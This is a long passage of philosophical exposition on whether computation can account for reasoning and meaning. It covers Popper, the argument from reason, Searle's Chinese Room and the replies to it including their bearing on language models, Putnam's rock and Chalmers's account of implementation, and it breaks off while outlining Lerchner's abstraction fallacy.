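Computationalists can also reject line 5 of Popper's argument. The physicalist in the dialogue denies that abstract things exist, but computationalism is a theory about minds, and nothing in it rules out numbers or standards of logic. Computationalists already explain thinking in terms of programs, and a machine table is as abstract as *Hamlet*. They can hold that everyone who reasons is a physical thing and still accept that the standards for judging reasoning are abstract.

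Popper would ask how something abstract could affect a physical brain. In *Three Worlds*, he proposed that whatever can affect physical things, directly or indirectly, is real. He considered scientific theories real because they have changed the physical world, far more than tools such as screwdrivers have. He believed that theories do this through people's minds, and that the physical world is therefore open to influences from outside it.

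The biologist John Maynard Smith, once a pupil of Haldane's, objected to this in the London Review of Books. Popper's concept of falsification, the idea that scientists should try to refute their theories, may influence how a scientist connects some instruments. But Maynard Smith argued that the concept's physical representation in the brain is what influences the scientist's hands. He admitted he couldn't prove that nothing immaterial ever makes a neuron fire, but he objected to the idea because he wanted to know how brains work. If the interesting things brains do had no material causes, he thought, nobody could find out how they work.

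Maynard Smith's account leaves room for abstract facts in explanations. A father can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. That fact explains his failure without having any physical effect on the strawberries. Similarly, the validity of modus ponens helps explain why logically sound checkers made of silicon and of brass never lead from truths to falsehoods, although only chips and gears move anything inside them. So a computationalist can agree with Popper that standards of logic are real and matter, without supposing that they interfere with physical causes.

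Materialists who reject all abstract things have a harder task. They might say that a form of inference is valid if nobody ever produces a counterexample to it. But some forms are so long that nobody will ever write out an instance of them, so they would all count as valid. If the materialist appeals instead to counterexamples that people could produce, it isn't clear that these are any less abstract than Popper's standards. His argument is a serious problem for this kind of materialist, though not for computationalists in general.

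### The argument from reason

Feser thinks there is more in Popper's remarks about computers than this. In *Popper contra computationalism*, he connects them with the "argument from reason", a name for several related arguments that C. S. Lewis, Reppert and the philosopher William Hasker have defended. Popper asked what makes an inference valid, but the argument from reason is mainly about what makes a person draw it. Shortened a little, Feser's version goes like this:

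1. According to materialists, thinking is just one brain process leading to another in accordance with causal laws.
2. A brain process has the effects it has because of its physical properties, not because of what it means.
3. One thought can justify another only because of what the two thoughts mean.
4. Therefore, if materialism is true, nothing about our thoughts makes one of them a justification for another.
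5. Therefore, if materialism is true, none of our thoughts is justified, including the thought that materialism is true.

Feser illustrates line 2 with a calculator. If someone presses "1", "+", "1" and "=", the calculator displays "2" because of its electronics. It would still display "2" if people used those keys to ask whether Grandma drives a Buick and took "2" to mean "No, robots are stealing my luggage". Feser thinks the same is true of brains on the materialist's view. The brain processes for "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" would lead to the process for "Socrates is mortal" even if all three had meant something else.

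The first three lines don't imply the fourth, because physical properties might make one thought follow another while the meanings of the two thoughts make the first a good reason for the second. For example, the calculator's electronics make it display "2", which is the correct answer to 1 + 1. The argument needs the further premise that our inferences aren't in general reasonable if having good grounds makes no causal difference to which inferences we draw. Leadership University's *Lewis on Naturalism* includes this premise in its outline of C. S. Lewis's argument. The premise is plausible, because someone who chooses conclusions by rolling dice hasn't reasoned, even if the chosen conclusion happens to follow from the premises.

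*C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) quotes a thought experiment in which Hasker imagined a world physically identical to ours where nobody has any thoughts or feelings, and another where thoughts are attached to brain processes in some bizarre way. If physical causes are enough to produce every physical event, everything in these worlds happens as it does in ours, and people write the same books and give the same lectures on logic. Hasker concluded that, on this assumption, what people think makes no difference to what they do.

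### Causes and grounds

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised C. S. Lewis's version of the argument at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. Lewis had called physical causes irrational, and Anscombe replied that most of them are merely non-rational. We have reason to distrust a belief if it comes from something known to produce unreasonable beliefs, such as a strong prejudice. Neurons fire both when people reason well and when they reason badly, so the fact that a belief comes from firing neurons is not in itself a reason to distrust it.

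She also warned that the word "because" is ambiguous. It introduces a cause in "the pond froze because the night was cold" and a ground for belief in "the night must have been cold, because the pond is frozen". If we ask why Jones believes that the night was cold, somebody may describe the neurons that produced the belief, and Jones may point to the ice. Both answers can be correct, so finding the cause of Jones's belief doesn't deprive her of her grounds for it.

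C. S. Lewis accepted the criticism and rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition of *Miracles*. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compares the two versions and finds that Lewis replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" in the parts that mattered and began to rely on the ambiguity himself. Anscombe returned to the subject in 1981 and thought the new chapter was a real improvement, though she still found much to criticise. She agreed that nobody had yet answered this question: if Jones has grounds for her belief, what do they have to do with the fact that she came to believe it?

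Some of C. S. Lewis's defenders think that a belief's non-rational causes threaten its grounds after all. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* retells a story by the theologian Eric Mascall about a man who hates a certain bishop. The man argues that the bishop must be an alcoholic because some churchmen are alcoholics and the bishop is a churchman. A psychoanalyst who knows some logic tells him that the argument is invalid. The man answers that people think such arguments are invalid only because of something in their genes. Mascall meant that if all beliefs have non-rational causes, nobody can test an argument independently of those causes.

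But the man's answer is bad even if he is right about the genes. Some animals are cats, and Rex is an animal, but Rex is a dog. This counterexample shows that the argument is invalid, whatever caused the psychoanalyst to mention it. The psychoanalyst's judgement and anyone's recognition that Rex isn't a cat may both have physical causes, but that is no reason to doubt them. Reppert, who defends the argument from reason, isn't optimistic about versions that cast doubt on reasoning as a whole. He prefers to assume that people sometimes reason well and to ask which theory best explains how they do it.

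### How form can follow meaning

The sound proof checker is a simple example of Fodor's idea that a mechanism can respond only to the form of its symbols and still preserve truth. Only the shapes of the symbols affect what the checker does, but its designer has arranged it so that differences in shape match the differences in meaning that matter for logic. If the premises had been "if P then Q" and "Q", their shapes would have been different, and the checker would have rejected the conclusion "P". So, in a legitimate sense, the presence of good grounds makes a difference to what the checker does.

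This is also an answer to the question that C. S. Lewis asked and Anscombe left open. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a brain can only be a syntactic engine, which responds to the form of its states, but that evolution and learning have made it behave much like a semantic engine, which would respond directly to their meaning. The likeness isn't perfect, as the monkey's habit of inferring leopards from silence shows. Dennett's account allows for such mistakes, as a theory of human reasoning must.

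Feser can reply that the calculator would display "2" whatever the symbols meant, so their meaning has no effect. This is true of a calculator, because its symbols have only derived meaning, which people can change without touching the machine. But line 2 of the argument and Hasker's second world both require that brain states could have had quite different meanings while everything else about them stayed the same. On Millikan's theory, this is impossible. If a mouse's brain state is about cats because it has helped mice to escape from cats, nobody can make it about Buicks without changing that history. A functionalist will likewise say that a state with the causes and effects of a belief about cats can't be a belief about luggage.

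This reply won't persuade someone who already rejects every theory on which physical facts determine meaning. But then the argument from reason depends on a prior argument that physical facts can't determine meaning, such as Kripke's or Popper's own argument about naming, and doesn't by itself show that physical reasoners are impossible.

### Conforming to a standard and recognising it

The sound proof checker conforms to modus ponens, but it doesn't seem to recognise modus ponens as a standard. If a stray particle flipped its bit, it would accept the bad inferences just as it had accepted the good ones. A person who used the faulty checker's rule and concluded that 6 was divisible by 4 could realise that something was wrong with the rule. Popper thought this kind of self-criticism was essential to reasoning.

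We can easily build some self-criticism into a machine by adding a second program that tests each rule the checker uses. There are only four ways for P and Q to be true or false. If P is false and Q is true, logicians count "if P then Q" as true, so the faulty rule leads from two true premises to a false conclusion. The second program finds this case and resets the bit. It would never reset the bit in a sound checker, because modus ponens doesn't fail in any of the four cases.

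A follower of Popper can say that the machine now merely conforms to two standards, modus ponens and the requirement that rules shouldn't lead from truth to falsehood. A third program could check the second, and so on, without the machine ever recognising anything. But people can't go on checking for ever either. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "if P then Q" and "P" but refuses to accept "Q" until Achilles adds another premise, that if the first two are true, Q must be true. The tortoise accepts this premise too and then asks for a further one. Nobody would ever reach a conclusion if each step required them to consult another rule first, so at some point Jones, too, draws the conclusion without consulting one.

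So recognising a standard can't always mean consulting a further one. A computationalist might say that recognising a standard means being able to find counterexamples to a rule, give it up because of them and explain to others what was wrong with it, and that a sufficiently complicated machine could do all this. C. S. Lewis thought that recognising a standard took an act of insight, in which the truth alone determines what a person believes. As Anscombe complained, he never explored what such an act would be.

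The computationalist's answer is more informative but incomplete. To see what is wrong with the faulty rule, Jones has to know what it is for a conclusion to be false. The program that resets the bit only handles a mark, such as "F", in a certain way. Engineers know that "F" stands for "false" and designed the program accordingly. The program would reset the same bit even if it contained no information about what "F" means, or if nothing in it could count as knowing.

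## Searle's Chinese Room and the meaning of symbols

A program can handle the mark "F" correctly even if nothing in it knows that "F" means false. John Searle argued that this is true of every program. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI, the view that the right program is enough for a mind, concluded that the program literally understood the stories.

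Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and given a batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its characters to those in the first, and a third, with English rules specifying which characters to hand back. All the rules identify characters by shape alone. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and the characters he hands back answers.

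After a while the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and these answers look just as good. But he understands the English stories, while he doesn't even know that the Chinese ones are about restaurants. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

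### The premises

Searle later stated the general argument as a short list, in *Can Computers Think?* (Searle, 1984) and again in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990). In slightly different words, it goes like this:

1. Programs are formal: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents: a thought about Kansas City is about Kansas City.
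3. Form is not enough for content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Line 1 follows from what a program is, and few people dispute line 2, so the argument depends almost entirely on line 3. Searle thought line 3 was true as a matter of logic, and used the room to remind people of it. In the room he has all the rules and symbols he could need, but he still doesn't know what the characters mean.

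The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a shorter argument based on the room. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false.

Neither argument implies that machines can't think. Searle held that brains are machines and that they think. He wrote that if Martians had thoughts but only green slime in their heads, the slime would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. He left open whether silicon could have such powers, but denied that it could get them just by running a program. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish objections to the view that computation determines consciousness from objections to the possibility of conscious digital machines. Searle's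 argument is an objection of the first kind, applied to understanding.

### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scrap paper and the stores of characters. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. The reply therefore doesn't concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

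Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. Since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, he concluded that the system wouldn't either. This doesn't follow, because something can be true of a part of Searle without being true of Searle. His heart, for example, weighs about 300 grams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more relevant example from the philosopher Jack Copeland. Parts of a cricketer's brain may solve tensor equations to catch a ball, even if the cricketer has never heard of a tensor.

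The philosopher David Cole argued that if running the program does create understanding, the one who understands isn't Searle. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't give Searle's height or breakfast. A suitable program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny in Korean that it knew any Chinese. Cole's version is known as the virtual mind reply, because the mind that understands would be distinct from both Searle and the room, as two characters in a video game are distinct from each other and from the console.

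Searle considered the idea that his head might contain two subsystems, one for each language, and replied that they would be nothing alike. The English one would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would know only that one squiggle comes after another. But his opponents deny this about the Chinese subsystem, and he can't establish it by reporting what he himself knows. His stronger objection was that the reply gives no reason, apart from the system's correct answers, to think the system understands. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that supporters of the reply can't say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese.

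### Cameras and water pipes

According to the robot reply, a computer that controlled a robot with a camera and arms could connect the symbol for hamburgers with the hamburgers it saw and picked up. Searle pointed out that anyone who says this tacitly concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world.

Searle also denied that adding a camera and arms would help. Suppose he sits in the robot's head and does the computer's job. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives a character and can't tell what it means. Jerry Fodor answered in 1980 that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and hamburgers, and that another kind might work. This seems right. On Millikan's theory,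 for instance, a mouse's brain state can be about cats although nothing inside the mouse knows what caused it. Fodor could also concede that computation alone isn't enough for meaning, because he had never claimed that it gives inner sentences their content. The concession is a problem only for those who think that the program is enough.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle with an argument by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into digits, and motors turn the program's results into movement. The program works only on the digits, so Bishop and Nasuto hold that the robot is as sealed off from the world as Searle is in his room. But the retina turns light into nerve impulses, and the rest of the brain receives only the impulses. If receiving only converted signals ruled out meaning, people's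 thoughts wouldn't be about anything either.

Bishop and Nasuto also treat organisms differently because organisms have to keep themselves alive. Hunger and pain make things matter to an animal, while nothing matters to a robot. They describe an experiment in which cultured rat neurons controlled a small robot and showed no sign of understanding. This is some evidence that living tissue isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that a metabolism is necessary. Their main subject is consciousness, and a need for food seems more relevant to feeling hungry than to grasping what "plus" means.

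A third reply, the brain simulator reply, is that a computer could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the simulation wouldn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Supporters of this reply concede that Schank's program may have been the wrong one, but not that all programs are insufficient, since the simulation is itself a program. Searle found this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagined himself operating a set of water pipes with a connection for each synapse. He would look up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers would come out at the far end. He thought it absurd to suppose that he and the pipes together understood Chinese.

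The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument has a different basis in the version with the pipes. Searle can tell that he doesn't understand Chinese, but he relies on intuition to conclude that plumbing can't understand anything. A brain doesn't sound much more promising if we describe it as salty water passing through membranes. Suppose surgeons replace Otto's failing neurons one by one with artificial ones, which Searle operates by remote control so that each does what the old one did. Otto talks about hamburgers just as he did before. Searle could say that Otto's words gradually lose their meaning, but Otto would still insist that he knew what he meant.

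Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated proof checker does check proofs. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like checking proofs, and the rainstorm example doesn't resolve it.

### The luminous room

If Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about the whole system, his case depends on how obvious it is that form can't produce content. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that this kind of obviousness is very weak evidence. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic pumps a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic wrongly concludes that light must be something else.

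| Searle's argument | The critic's argument |
|---|---|
| Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Form is not enough for content | Forces are not enough for luminance |
| So programs are not enough for minds | So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

The critic is wrong, because the moving magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light. A hand moves it too slowly by a factor of about 10^15, so the waves are far too long and weak for anyone to see. The third line seemed obvious only because people didn't yet know what light was. The Churchlands thought Searle was likewise relying on how little anybody knows about meaning. They also complained that his third line already contains most of his conclusion.

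Searle replied that the cases aren't alike, because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas 0s and 1s are abstract and have none. A real computer does have physical effects, such as heat and a humming noise, but these come from the hardware, which supporters of strong AI consider irrelevant. This overlooks physical effects that depend on how a machine is organised. Every machine that implements the table for Block's drinks machine gives a Coke after two nickels, whether it works by gears or by transistors, and this effect depends on an organisation that all these machines share. So Searle hasn't ruled out that understanding might also depend on organisation.

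The Churchlands' luminous room analogy gives no positive reason to think that form can produce meaning. Maxwell's supporters could point to many parallels between light and electromagnetic waves, but nobody has a comparably good account of how form could produce meaning. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room didn't understand Chinese. They had more hope for neural networks, which in their view don't handle symbols by rules and so escape the argument.

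Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and each do the job of one unit in such a network. Whatever they compute together, one person could compute alone, step by step. The Churchlands calculated that a fair simulation of a brain would need at least 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and saw no reason to assume that such a system couldn't think. Searle was right that an argument about all computation applies to networks too, but it is doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about a system that large.

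### Searle's question and Kripke's

Suppose someone sends in the Chinese for "What is 68 plus 57?" Native speakers can ask about any numbers, so, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out, the rule book must work for arbitrary sums and can't just be a list of answers. It could contain a procedure, such as adding by columns with Chinese numerals. Searle would follow it and hand back the characters for 125 without knowing that he had added anything, although he can add in English.

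Searle grants that he is following this particular procedure, and denies that following it makes the characters about numbers. In his 1990 article he imagined getting bored and deciding that the symbols stood for chess moves, while somebody looking through the window took them for stock-market predictions. The program is the same in each case, and nothing in it favours one interpretation over the others. (With a robot this would be less convincing, because the chess interpretation wouldn't explain why a certain character arrives whenever there is a hamburger.)

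Kripke questioned an assumption that Searle grants computationalists, that a machine runs a particular program. He asked what makes it true that a machine is adding by columns and not running some other program whose results differ only for numbers too long to write out. If no physical fact makes this true, computationalists aren't entitled to the assumption.

This is easy to miss in the Chinese Room because the rules are in English and Searle, who follows them, understands English. If a rule tells him to carry on until the numerals run out, he knows what that means and can notice if he has stopped too soon. An ordinary computer contains nobody who understands its instructions. Kripke's sceptic would also ask what makes it true that Searle means carry on by "carry on".

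A computationalist therefore has to explain both what determines which program a machine is running and what gives its symbols meaning. The machine's history might settle the program but leave the symbols meaningless, while a camera might connect a symbol with hamburgers but not settle what the machine computes for enormous numbers. Searle later moved closer to Kripke, arguing in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that syntax isn't part of a machine's physics either.

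### When the rule book is a trained network

Searle could also do the work of a large language model by hand. He would look up a list of numbers for each Chinese character, multiply and add them using enormous tables of numbers, and use the result to choose the next character. If the tables contained a hundred billion numbers and he used each one once, at one multiplication a second, every character would take him about three thousand years. He would not come to understand any Chinese by doing this.

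Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better performance doesn't answer his argument and poor performance doesn't support it. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) connects the Chinese Room with language models' failures in arithmetic, but Searle's room would get its sums right. Bishop and Nasuto discuss the opposite error, made by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was conscious, mainly because its conversation was so subtle and intelligent. Whatever the truth about Claude, the Chinese Room is a good reason not to rely on conversation alone as evidence.

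Defenders of the systems reply can point to more inside the system than they could in 1980. Schank's programmers supplied the information about restaurants themselves, so Searle could say that any meaning was in the minds of the programmers and users. But nobody chose the individual numbers in a trained network. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says that "syntax but no semantics" was arguably a fair description of the programs Searle had in mind, but that language models have a way of connecting words with meanings.

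Searle would answer that a list of numbers is only more symbols. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison to someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Finding out that the word for hamburger is closely related to the word for sandwich won't help someone who doesn't know what either one is.

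But a dictionary doesn't use its entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that findings about models' inner workings make it hard to dismiss them as mere imitators, even though they work differently from people. Suppose a network reading the hamburger story had an inner state for whether the man had paid, and used it in later answers as Othello-GPT used its states for the discs. The systems reply would then no longer depend only on the network's correct answers, because its defenders could say which part of the system carried the information and how the rest used it. Searle could still say that the state is just more form, and they would need a theory of reference to show that it was about the bill. He couldn't refute such a theory by pointing out that the man in the room hadn't noticed the state, since the theory doesn't require him to.

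It has become harder to say what the system is, though. The same network can answer as a cheerful shop assistant in one conversation and as a gloomy poet in another. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which is about consciousness, accepts that a machine's behaviour and architecture can reasonably change how likely people think it is to be conscious, but objects that people often haven't established which entity they are talking about. The same question arises about understanding. Cole's argument suggests that if the shop assistant and the poet have incompatible memories and beliefs, the network can't be identical with both of them, so the network, like Searle, may not be what understands.

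## Whether computation depends on an observer

In the Chinese Room, Searle assumed that he was running a particular program. An ordinary computer has only circuits and voltages, and computationalists need an account of implementation that explains how these amount to running a program. By 1990 Searle had come to think that they do so only because the people who use the machine interpret them that way. If he was right, computation can't explain what minds are, because computation would itself depend on minds.

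### Putnam's rock

On the simple mapping account of implementation, a physical system implements a computation during some period if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that they follow one another in the right order. The account puts no other restriction on the pairing, so it is very easy to satisfy. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam, who had by then given up functionalism, set out to prove how easy.

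Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. The proof, which Chalmers quotes at length, relies on the principle that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly.

Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, "on" and "off", so that a three-step run goes "on", "off", "on". Suppose also that a rock sits on a beach from 12:00 to 12:03. Let r1 be the list of all the exact physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the list for the second and r3 the list for the third. The rock is never in the same exact state twice, so no state is on two lists. We now pair "on" with being in any state on r1 or r3, and "off" with being in any state on r2.

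| Time | Rock's state is on list | Indicator light | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | On | Green |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | Off | Amber |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | On | Red |

Under this pairing, the rock goes from on to off to on, so it implements the indicator light. If we pair each list with a colour instead, it implements a traffic light. Longer runs need more lists, but the same method works for an automaton of any size. So if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, the rock has a mind. Bishop and Nasuto draw the same conclusion about consciousness and extend it to clouds, rivers and the economy.

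Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton that takes in coins and gives out drinks. For automata with inputs and outputs, he argued instead that a system implements every automaton whose outward behaviour it shares. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. On Putnam's argument, the first machine also runs the second machine's program. What goes on inside would then make no difference, and functionalism would reduce to the behaviourism that Putnam had attacked with the example of the two paralysed animals.

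Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. Under the right interpretation, he thought, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics. A physicist can describe a laptop completely in terms of charges and voltages, without mentioning 0s, 1s or programs. Computation would then be observer-relative, in the same way that a stone is a paperweight only because somebody uses it to hold down paper. In the Chinese Room, Searle had argued that symbols don't acquire meaning just because a machine handles them by rules. He now denied that a machine contains any symbols until somebody treats its voltages as symbols.

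### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objected that Putnam had considered only what the rock actually did. He didn't rely on another possible objection, that "being in a state on r1 or r3" is an arbitrary list rather than a real state of the rock, because he doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support it. Lewis, who thought addition was objectively more natural than quus, might have been more hopeful about such a distinction.

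If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been slightly cooler, so it probably wouldn't have been in any of the states on r2, and the "indicator light" wouldn't have turned off. A real indicator light turns off after it has been on, whatever the weather. Putnam had argued that someone who knew all the laws of nature could deduce the rock's state in the second minute from its state in the first, but this person would also need to know what would happen around the rock during the second minute. Chalmers compared the rock's behaviour with a force that acts between two bodies only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, which nobody would call a law of gravity.

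Most automata also have transitions that don't occur on a given occasion. If a customer puts two nickels into Block's drinks machine, it goes from S1 to S2 and back. Its table also specifies what a dime would have done in each state, and a machine that implements the table must be able to respond that way even if nobody ever inserts a dime. Putnam's method matches the rock only to a single run. A film of Jones adding 68 and 57 likewise matches what she did, but if the question had been different, she would have written something else, while the film would still show the same answer.

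Chalmers then partly repaired Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever the conditions, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. We can pair the automaton's states with combinations of clock time and dial setting. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states stand for a run from one starting state. When it is at 2, they stand for a run from another, and so on for every starting state. Every transition is then reliable, including those that don't occur. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

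This result shows how simple automata without inputs are. Each state has only one possible successor, so they run through a fixed sequence and can't respond to anything. Once we add inputs, a clock isn't enough, because it does the same thing whatever the input. But a complete record of past inputs is enough, because each possible record can stand for the state that the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The lazy machine could therefore implement the prime-testing program if it had a dial and kept a list of the numbers it had received. By the same reasoning, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states if each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

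Chalmers thought that this result was troubling but that it depended on treating a state as a single item without parts. He therefore introduced the combinatorial state automaton, whose overall state is a list of values, one for each of its parts. Its table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values of the parts and on the input. A physical system implements it only if:

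1. each part of the automaton corresponds to a separate region of the system; and
2. for every combination of values and inputs, whether or not it ever occurs, the system would go into the right next combination and produce the right output.

An automaton with a hundred on-off parts has 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of states, and its transition table has an entry for each. A rock has many regions, but there is no reason to think that any hundred of them would affect one another as the table requires for every combination. Adding a clock and a dial doesn't help, because changing one part must still have the right effects on the others.

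Strange exceptions are still possible, because if every part kept a complete record of what all the parts had been doing, we could find a pairing that satisfied the definition. But with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. Chalmers concluded that no physically possible system works like this, though he admitted that his definition should exclude such systems anyway. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but left the details open. His definition may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory, and a piece of data may not have a region of its own.

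Even with these unresolved problems, Chalmers's reply defeats Putnam's theorem as an argument against computationalism. It also answers Searle's example of the wall, which has no parts that would store a letter if somebody pressed a key. Most objects do implement several automata, and everything implements an automaton with one state that it never leaves. People choose which of these automata to mention, but their choice doesn't make the description true. Chalmers didn't claim to have shown that implementing the right automaton produces a mind, and he called showing this the harder part of the task.

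### A gate that is both "and" and "or"

Chalmers's conditions don't fully determine what a machine computes. For example, the same logic gate computes "and" if we read a high voltage as 1 and "or" if we read it as 0.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

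Both readings satisfy the requirement about inputs that don't occur, since the table covers every input. Dividing the system into parts doesn't decide between them either, because we can reverse the reading of every part at once. Chalmers noted that there are generally further restrictions on how we may map inputs and outputs, but he didn't say what they were.

This problem is much milder than Putnam's. If we may read each of the gate's three wires either way, there are eight readings, which give eight of the sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. None of these eight functions is "one or the other but not both". If the output of one gate is also an input to other gates of the same kind, and we want them all to count as computing the same function, only "and" and "or" are left. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that a more complex system allows fewer consistent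 readings, but insist that some choice always remains.

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define computational indeterminacy as the case in which a system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which one it is computing. Shagrir has recently debated such cases with the philosopher Frances Egan.

Egan believes that computation is a real feature of some physical systems. The vision scientist David Marr theorized that part of the visual system computes a function that smooths an image and measures how quickly light intensity changes across it, which helps to find edges. Egan explains in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that this theory pairs states of neural firing with the function's inputs and outputs, and that each state paired with an input causes the state paired with the correct output. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff objected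 that such a theory can't be literally true because it ignores the noise in real brains. Egan replied that laptops are noisy too, so on Kirchhoff's view they wouldn't compute either.

But Egan also holds that what the neurons' states represent, such as edges, isn't part of the computational theory. She calls it a "gloss", which people add for explanation. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that we sometimes need this gloss to say which function a system computes. His example is a gate that connects two touch sensors to a robotic arm and has a high output if at least one input is high. If touching a sensor makes its voltage high and a high output moves the arm, touching either sensor moves the arm, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes "or". If touching a sensor instead makes its voltage low and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only if somebody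 touches both sensors, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes "and". The gate is the same in both cases, so Shagrir concludes that the difference lies in what its voltages represent.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. The sensors send different voltages to the gate in the two set-ups, and Egan holds that once we have specified how the gate responds to each voltage, its computation is fully determined. Egan is right that an engineer could predict every movement of the arm without mentioning what anything represents, but the engineer wouldn't mention "and" or "or" either, only voltages. Shagrir had already argued that if the theory doesn't distinguish "and" from "or", the mathematical function is just as much a gloss as the edges are, whereas Egan wants it to be part of the theory. Egan could include the wiring of the sensors and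 the arm in the theory, which would settle which function the gate computes without appealing to meaning. The gate's function would then depend on things outside the gate, as it did with the car-park barrier, but not on anybody's interpretation.

### How Kripke's problem differs

Kripke's argument is easy to confuse with Putnam's because both concern which program a machine is running. Putnam argues that too many computations match what a machine does, while Kripke argues that even a complete account of what it does, and would do in other circumstances, does not settle what it should do.

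Suppose everybody agrees to read high voltages in the four-bit adder as 1. That settles whether its gates compute "and" or "or", but not whether 1 is the wrong answer for 9 + 8. The rock, by contrast, can't make a mistake in following the program, because we made up the pairing afterwards to fit whatever the rock had done.

Chalmers's reply to Putnam adds facts about what the machine would do in other circumstances. Kripke had already considered such facts, and they don't help against him, because some of the things a machine would do are malfunctions. His question arises even within Chalmers's definition. Any laptop would fail to go into the right next state if lightning struck it, so no laptop implements anything unless we make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Chalmers leaves open whether to make one. If we do, we have to say which circumstances are extraordinary, and for a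 machine with a stuck bit or a missing wire, that comes close to asking what counts as a malfunction.

### The abstraction fallacy

In March 2026, Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revived the idea that computation depends on an observer and used it to argue that no program could make a machine conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, compares computation with a map. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical process as if it were the process. The argument goes roughly like this:

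1. Computation requires a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
2. Voltages and other physical quantities vary continuously and don't come sorted into symbols.
3. Only a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, can sort them into symbols.
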